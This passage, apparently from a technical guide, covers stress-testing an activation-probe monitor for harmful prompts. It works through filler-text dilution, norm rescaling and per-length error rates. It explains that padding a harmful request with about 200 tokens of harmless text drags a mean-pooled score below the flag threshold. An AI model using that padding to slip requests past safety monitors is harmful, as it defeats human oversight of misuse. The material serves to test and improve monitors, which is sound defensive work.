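The developer repeats the filler test on the refitted monitor. Benign prompts correctly score 0 with or without filler. One harmful request of 59 tokens scores 4.0 alone but 0.91 after 200 tokens of filler, which is below the threshold of 3.0.

This looks like dependence on position, but it is what averaging predicts. If the request's tokens still score 4 each and the filler scores 0, the average is

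(59 × 4 + 200 × 0) / 259 = 0.91

Scoring only the request's tokens gives a score of 4.0 again, and putting the filler after the request also gives 0.91. The request's activations haven't changed, so dilution explains the entire drop.

Chen and colleagues used a similar check on text-based classifiers. Showing a classifier only the harmful passage raised the detection rate from 47.8% to 70.2%, while showing it the same amount of random surrounding text instead lowered the rate to 24.0%. Shortening the input alone therefore did not restore detection.

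Under this explanation, the probe's direction is sound, but an attacker could still hide a harmful request by adding harmless text. The monitor therefore needs a different pooling method, such as the maximum of rolling means that Kramár and colleagues tested.

#### Rescale all tokens to equal norm

Removing the largest outliers leaves smaller differences in norm. To remove these too, the developer divides each token's activation by its norm before pooling, multiplies it by a common constant, refits the probe and compares the results on matched prompts. A large improvement suggests that high-norm tokens were still distorting the score. A large decline could mean that the norm carries useful content or that it is still a shortcut. The norm baseline on matched prompts helps distinguish these explanations, because a result near 0.50 would mean that the norm alone predicts little.

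In the example, the matched AUROC is 0.91 before rescaling and 0.90 after it, and the norm baseline is 0.52, so norm is no longer a concern. Rescaling alone would not have fully fixed the original monitor. Reducing the BOS token's norm from 560 to 40 would have changed that token's score from −60 to about −4.3, which would still lower the average of a 25-token prompt by 0.17.

#### Report TPR at 1% FPR by position and length

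Finally, the developer sets one threshold that flags 1% of all benign prompts and reports the false positive and false negative rates for each length and position. Setting a separate threshold for each group would hide differences that users would experience. Error rates that vary widely between groups are a sign of failure, even if the overall AUROC is high.

Each group needs many benign prompts. If a monitor flags 10 of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. For the refitted monitor, with 1,000 matched prompts of each class in each length group, the results are:

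| Length of prompt | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.8% | 45% |
| Medium | 0.9% | 35% |
| Long | 0.3% | 19% |

The catch rate stays between 32% and 34% when the request moves within prompts of the same length. The remaining weakness is therefore prompt length, and the pattern is what dilution would produce. If the developer switches to rolling means, repeats the tests and finds similar catch rates in all three groups, the monitor could still have an AUROC of only 0.64 on pairs that share vocabulary but differ in intent. It would then still be largely a keyword detector.
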